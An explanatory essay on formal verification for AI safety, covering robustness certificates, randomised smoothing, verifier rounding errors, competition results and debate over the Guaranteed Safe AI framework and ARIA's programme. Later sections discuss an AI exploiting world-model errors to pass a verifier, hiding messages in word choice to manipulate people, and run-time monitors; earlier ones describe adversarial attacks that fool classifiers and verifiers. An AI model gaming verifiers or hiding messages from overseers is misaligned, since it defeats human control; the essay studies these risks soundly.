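A proof can rule out some serious security flaws without a complete specification of the program. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a library that protected a large share of the web. A computer could send a server a tiny message, claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and ask for it back. The server returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and private keys. A proof of memory safety would have ruled out Heartbleed. Memory safety is a requirement for almost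 any program, so the proof would not have required the enormous job of specifying everything OpenSSL should do.

Such flaws are common. Matt Miller of Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory-safety problems. Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022. During that time it moved much of its new code to memory-safe languages such as Rust, which is the most likely explanation for the fall, though the timing doesn't prove it. A language can enforce a generic property in every program written in it, so nobody has to write a new specification for each one. Such enforcement probably also explains much of lean-zip's record of no memory errors in its own code.

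Memory safety also matters for other guarantees, such as correct payments, so there is good reason to want it first. An attacker who can write to the wrong part of memory may be able to replace a program's instructions or data, and a proof about the original program then no longer applies to what is running.

Guarantees that hold without a complete specification help less with mistakes that need no attacker and break no general rule. An AI agent that sends a permitted $400 refund to the wrong customer hasn't misused memory, leaked a secret or exceeded its refund limit. To rule out this mistake, someone has to specify who is owed the money.

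## Proofs about AI models and their behaviour in the world

With enough effort, a shop can write down who is owed a refund, but nobody knows how to specify which pictures show a stop sign. People recognise one in the rain, from the side or behind a branch, but a specification would have to pick out the right arrays of pixel values from all the possible ones. Researchers therefore prove the narrower claim that small changes to a particular picture don't change the label a neural network gives it.

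### Robustness certificates

A network receives a picture x as a list of numbers and returns a label f(x). The property to prove is:

**for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)**

In other words, every picture within distance ε of x gets the same label. A proof of this for a particular x is called a robustness certificate. Distance is often measured as the largest change to any single number in the picture. If brightness has 255 steps and ε is 2/255, each number can go up or down by up to two steps. People would not notice such a change, but an attacker can often find one that makes an ordinary network mislabel the picture. Testing can't rule this out, because there are too many pictures to check. Even a 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 numbers, and if each can take five values, the number of possible pictures has more than 2,000 digits.

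Bound propagation covers them all at once by calculating with ranges. Take a toy network with one input x, which can be anything from −2 to 2, and two neurons:

`h₁ = max(0, x)`, `h₂ = max(0, −x)`, `score = 3 − h₁ − h₂`

The network answers "stop sign" if the score is positive.

1. Since x is between −2 and 2, h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 2.
2. The score is therefore at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. This doesn't prove that the label stays the same.
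3. The bound is too pessimistic, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 2. The verifier splits the problem in two. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and the score is at least 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and the score is again at least 1.
4. The score is positive in both cases, so every input in the range gets the label "stop sign".

This splitting is called branch and bound. Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers track how the neurons depend on one another, which gives tighter ranges and fewer splits. Another approach turns the network into a set of constraints for a solver, which looks for an input within distance ε that gets a different label or shows that there is none.

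### Randomised smoothing

Another method treats the network as a black box, which makes it practical for much larger ones. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its standard formula in 2019. It starts with any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To label a picture, g makes many copies, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number, and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same label to every picture within this distance:

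**R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))**

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two points are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The formula works because moving the picture slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, moving the picture a distance d lowers the top label's point on the bell curve by d/σ and raises its rival's by the same amount. After a move of 0.5, the points are 1.326 and −1.326, or probabilities of 91 and 9 percent. At a distance of 1.16 both labels reach 50 percent, and beyond that the answer could change.

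This distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a distance of 1.16 is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a small picture, each number can change by about five brightness steps out of 255. In a photograph with 150,528 numbers, each can change by less than one step.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so people estimate it by sampling. If f answers "stop sign" for all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can be 99.9 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to about 1.9. The formula for the radius is proved, but it relies on an estimate of p_A that may be too high. At 99.9 percent confidence, the procedure may overestimate p_A once in 1,000 times, so someone who certifies 10,000 pictures could get about ten faulty certificates. The guarantee also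 applies only to g, not to the original classifier, and g has to run the network many times for each answer.

### Distance as a stand-in for "looks the same"

People want pictures that look the same to get the same label. A limit on the distance between pixel values is only a stand-in for this. Moving a picture of thin black and white stripes one pixel to the side can change every pixel value by the maximum amount, although the picture looks the same.

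Attackers don't have to stay within the certified distance either. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign in 85 percent of the frames filmed from a moving car. People could still see that it was a stop sign. The stickers changed a few pixels by much more than the small change a typical certificate allows for each pixel.

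The limit can also be too large. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that people could make a handwritten digit look like a different one while staying within a distance that researchers had used for certificates. A network certified at that distance has to keep its original answer, which is now wrong. A specification based on a distance limit can therefore be both underspecified and too strict.

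A certificate also doesn't establish that the original label was right. A network that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign can have a valid certificate for that label. For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness.

Some researchers have tried specifications that are closer to what people mean. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an indoor camera moves or turns slightly. It is sensible to require a robot to handle such movements, but those tested are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In other tests, a second neural network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier proves that the classifier classifies them all correctly.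 The proof covers the images the generator produces, so someone still has to judge whether those are the slanted digits people had in mind.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a running network rounds its results. Suppose a network calculates (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216. The exact answer is x. If x is 1, ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the sum to 16,777,216, so the answer is 0. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used large numbers that cancel like this to build a network that a verifier wrongly certified as robust.

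A verifier can also be wrong about ordinary networks that nobody designed to fool it. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard reported finding pictures that ordinary trained networks mislabelled when run, although a verifier had "proved" that no such pictures existed within the same distance of the originals. The mathematics behind the verifier was sound, but it described a network with slightly different arithmetic from the one that ran.

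The competition's organisers have had trouble with rounding too. They used to accept counterexamples that slightly broke a specification's limits. As Ladner and colleagues point out, one tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample", and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its result can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. The organisers also fixed the software that evaluates the networks, which makes the decisions repeatable. A car with a different chip could still round differently. One entrant, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

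### What verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tests. The 2026 competition had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets of tests. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The tool uses bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

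Those numbers make the problem look closer to solved than it is, because the organisers and participants choose cases that tools have some chance of settling within a time limit. The networks' certified accuracy is a better guide to the guarantees available. One researcher tested networks he had created, which he describes as the state of the art in certified robustness, by running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each.

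| Pictures | Allowed change to each number | Labelled correctly | Labelled correctly and certified | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training a network to be certifiable greatly lowers its accuracy. Ordinary networks label more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but a network certified for changes of 8/255, which are still hard to see, labels barely half of the unaltered images correctly.

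Size is also a problem. Large language models have many billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, and some of its tests change only a single pixel. The two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have fewer than 80,000 each.

The competition comes closest to language in 1,080 tests on sentence classifiers. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether she is talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew a box around their lists, and tested whether verifiers could prove that everything in the box gets the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the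 lists, and a rewording that nobody generated might fall outside the box. The developers of NeuralSAT, another entrant, have started work on verifying GPT-style models directly, but proving anything comparable about a frontier model is a long way off.

The verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they may not notice a false proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. Most verifiers produce a verdict without a certificate that a separate program could check. This matters more now that AI systems write verifiers. Vibecheck, the second-place tool, came from two months of work with Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. But its users have to trust its code, whereas Lean users can check a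 proof without trusting whatever wrote it. The organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

A robustness certificate covers a network's outputs, but people worry more about the effects of those outputs. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI systems and the machines around them should provably meet safety requirements. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted location. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling drugs. He also described a way to avoid proofs about neural networks. In what he called a toy example, his group extracted the algorithm that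 a small network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it in Python and verified it in Dafny.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework with three parts. Suppose an AI system designs molecules for a DNA synthesiser.

- **The world model** predicts what would happen as a result of each output. Here it would have to predict what a molecule does inside a human body. It has to be detailed enough to express the safety specification, and it has to represent what its makers don't know.
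- **The safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, such as a chance of causing disease below one in a million. The framework's authors would ideally like society to set such limits by collective deliberation.
- **The verifier** shows that the output meets the specification according to the world model. It could supply a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing.

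The verifier checks only the design, so nobody has to understand how the AI system produced it. The framework is similar in this way to a gateway that checks an agent's actions against a policy, except that the verifier also evaluates each action's consequences.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. At the weak end, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and a black-box AI system interprets a specification in ordinary language. At the strong end, the world model is a verified simplification of the laws of physics, and the specification includes everything people might want. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss approaches in between, such as having AI systems write a world model as a readable program that experts then audit. A single system can mix these approaches.

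One intermediate option is a logical specification that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. This would make it easier to write a rule about harm, but it brings back the problem of the stop sign. A proof that an AI system never does anything the network classifies as harmful rules out harm only to the extent that the network classifies it correctly.

### Specifying harm

The most obvious objection to the framework is that nobody can define harm completely. Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree, calling "harm" a vague predicate with disputed cases. A rule against harmful advice would also need an extremely detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and how. Forbidding only advice that the AI system itself "believes" to be harmful would avoid the need for such a model, but somebody would then have to extract beliefs from a neural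 network.

The main answer from proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI is to use narrower conditions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, recommends specifying which states a system must avoid in a particular setting, without trying to capture human preferences as a whole. For a power grid, this could mean keeping the voltage within set limits. This works well where engineers already know which states are dangerous. It gives a partial guarantee, as memory safety does for programs.

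The difficulty of verifying a DNA synthesiser depends on the specification. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating the human body. A commenter on his essay replied that the proposal was to prevent the synthesis of certain pathogens, which is a question about the machine. Both are right, but about different specifications. A rule against making anything on a list of pathogens is feasible to specify, but it would not cover a newly designed virus. Covering that virus with a rule against making anything harmful would require a model of the body that nobody has. Dickson had grounds for addressing this broader specification, because Dalrymple and colleagues do discuss limiting the risk from any given sequence.

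### World models that are wrong

Dickson's broader complaint is that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its onboard software, but the guarantee did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, about 40 percent of missions would still fail with perfect software.

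He then lists what a model of harm to people would need. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. They call a model a sound over-approximation if it covers everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. For example, a driverless car's model of a pedestrian might cover walking in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. In two seconds she could be anywhere within 6 metres, so a car that stays out of that circle won't hit her, whatever she does.

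This meets Dickson's demand for complete data about starting conditions, since nobody needs to map the pedestrian's brain. But in 30 seconds she could be anywhere within 90 metres, and a car that had to avoid the whole circle could hardly drive through a city. And if she runs at 5 metres per second, the model is no longer sound. Zac Hatfield-Dodds was at the workshop where the framework was drafted but does not accept its main claims. He doubts that anyone can produce over-approximations that are both sound and useful for the problems that matter. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the biological proposals would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

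The defenders' answer for the car is to verify only a couple of steps ahead. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system as long as a simpler backup could still bring it to safety. A run-time monitor switches to the backup if events depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless, but this objection is weak because a guarantee can depend on assumptions that a monitor checks. The more serious limitation is that the design needs a safe state to return to. A car can usually stop, but nobody can recall a virus after its release or a false rumour after it has spread widely.

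### Probabilities instead of certainty

Dickson says the framework's supporters promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this is unfair, because the specification can contain probabilities and the aim is a quantifiable limit on the failure rate. He is right about what the framework says, and a proven limit of one in a million would be very valuable.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the probability that a plan proven safe in a world model is also safe in reality. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the plan is proven safe for n steps, that probability is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99 percent for 10 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. The formula is correct, but no proof can supply ε. People have to estimate it from experience with the model, which may be a poor guide once a capable AI system is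 making the plans. Just as provers tend to find the loopholes in flawed formal statements, a system that searches for plans that pass the verifier could end up favouring those that exploit the world model's mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous plan needs accurate predictions for only one course of events, while a safety proof has to cover every course of events that the specification forbids. The system's own predictions may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

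They are more convincing when they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. That is a good reason to build explicit models and let other people criticise them, but writing the assumptions down doesn't make them true.

### Persuasion and hidden messages

Human psychology is probably the hardest case. Defenders present the framework as a way to use AI systems that are too manipulative to talk to directly. One commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and nobody has given a convincing answer.

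The defenders' best idea is to limit what the system can communicate. If it has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, so it can't hide a message in its choice of words. This would work for finding the prime factors of a number, where the answer can be written in one standard way, but not for writing a report or designing a drug, where many answers are acceptable. For such tasks, defenders suggest limiting how much choice the system has, which would reduce the opportunity for manipulation but not eliminate it.

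### Where ARIA's programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has been testing some of these ideas since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

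Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, reports that AI progressed faster than the programme's leaders had expected, which led them to move £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof. An interview published by ARIA (2025) adds that they had come to expect ordinary frontier models to supply many of the abilities they needed. They also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects will share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure, including software that contains AI agents.

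The stated reasons for this change were speed and politics, so it doesn't show that the original idea was impossible. But it moves the programme towards problems that its critics always considered suitable for verification. Programs and chips have precise descriptions, and verified components have already withstood determined attackers. Ammann cites an American programme in which seL4 helped to protect a helicopter's computers during sustained attacks by a red team. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but argues that it can't replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

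Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling and specification, at least until it was too late to matter. Since 2024, AI systems have become very good at proofs, but progress on models of biology or society is much harder to see. Ammann expects people's attention to shift to specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. Her plan includes research on how to find out what the people affected by a system want, and how to combine their answers when they disagree.

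It also takes up Dickson's last objection, that someone who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of her. A DNA synthesiser could have a faulty part or a hidden back door. A chatbot's users can't inspect it at all, and the company could replace the model overnight. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and suggests adapting methods from supply-chain security and cryptography that could tie a proof to a particular system without revealing the system's secrets.
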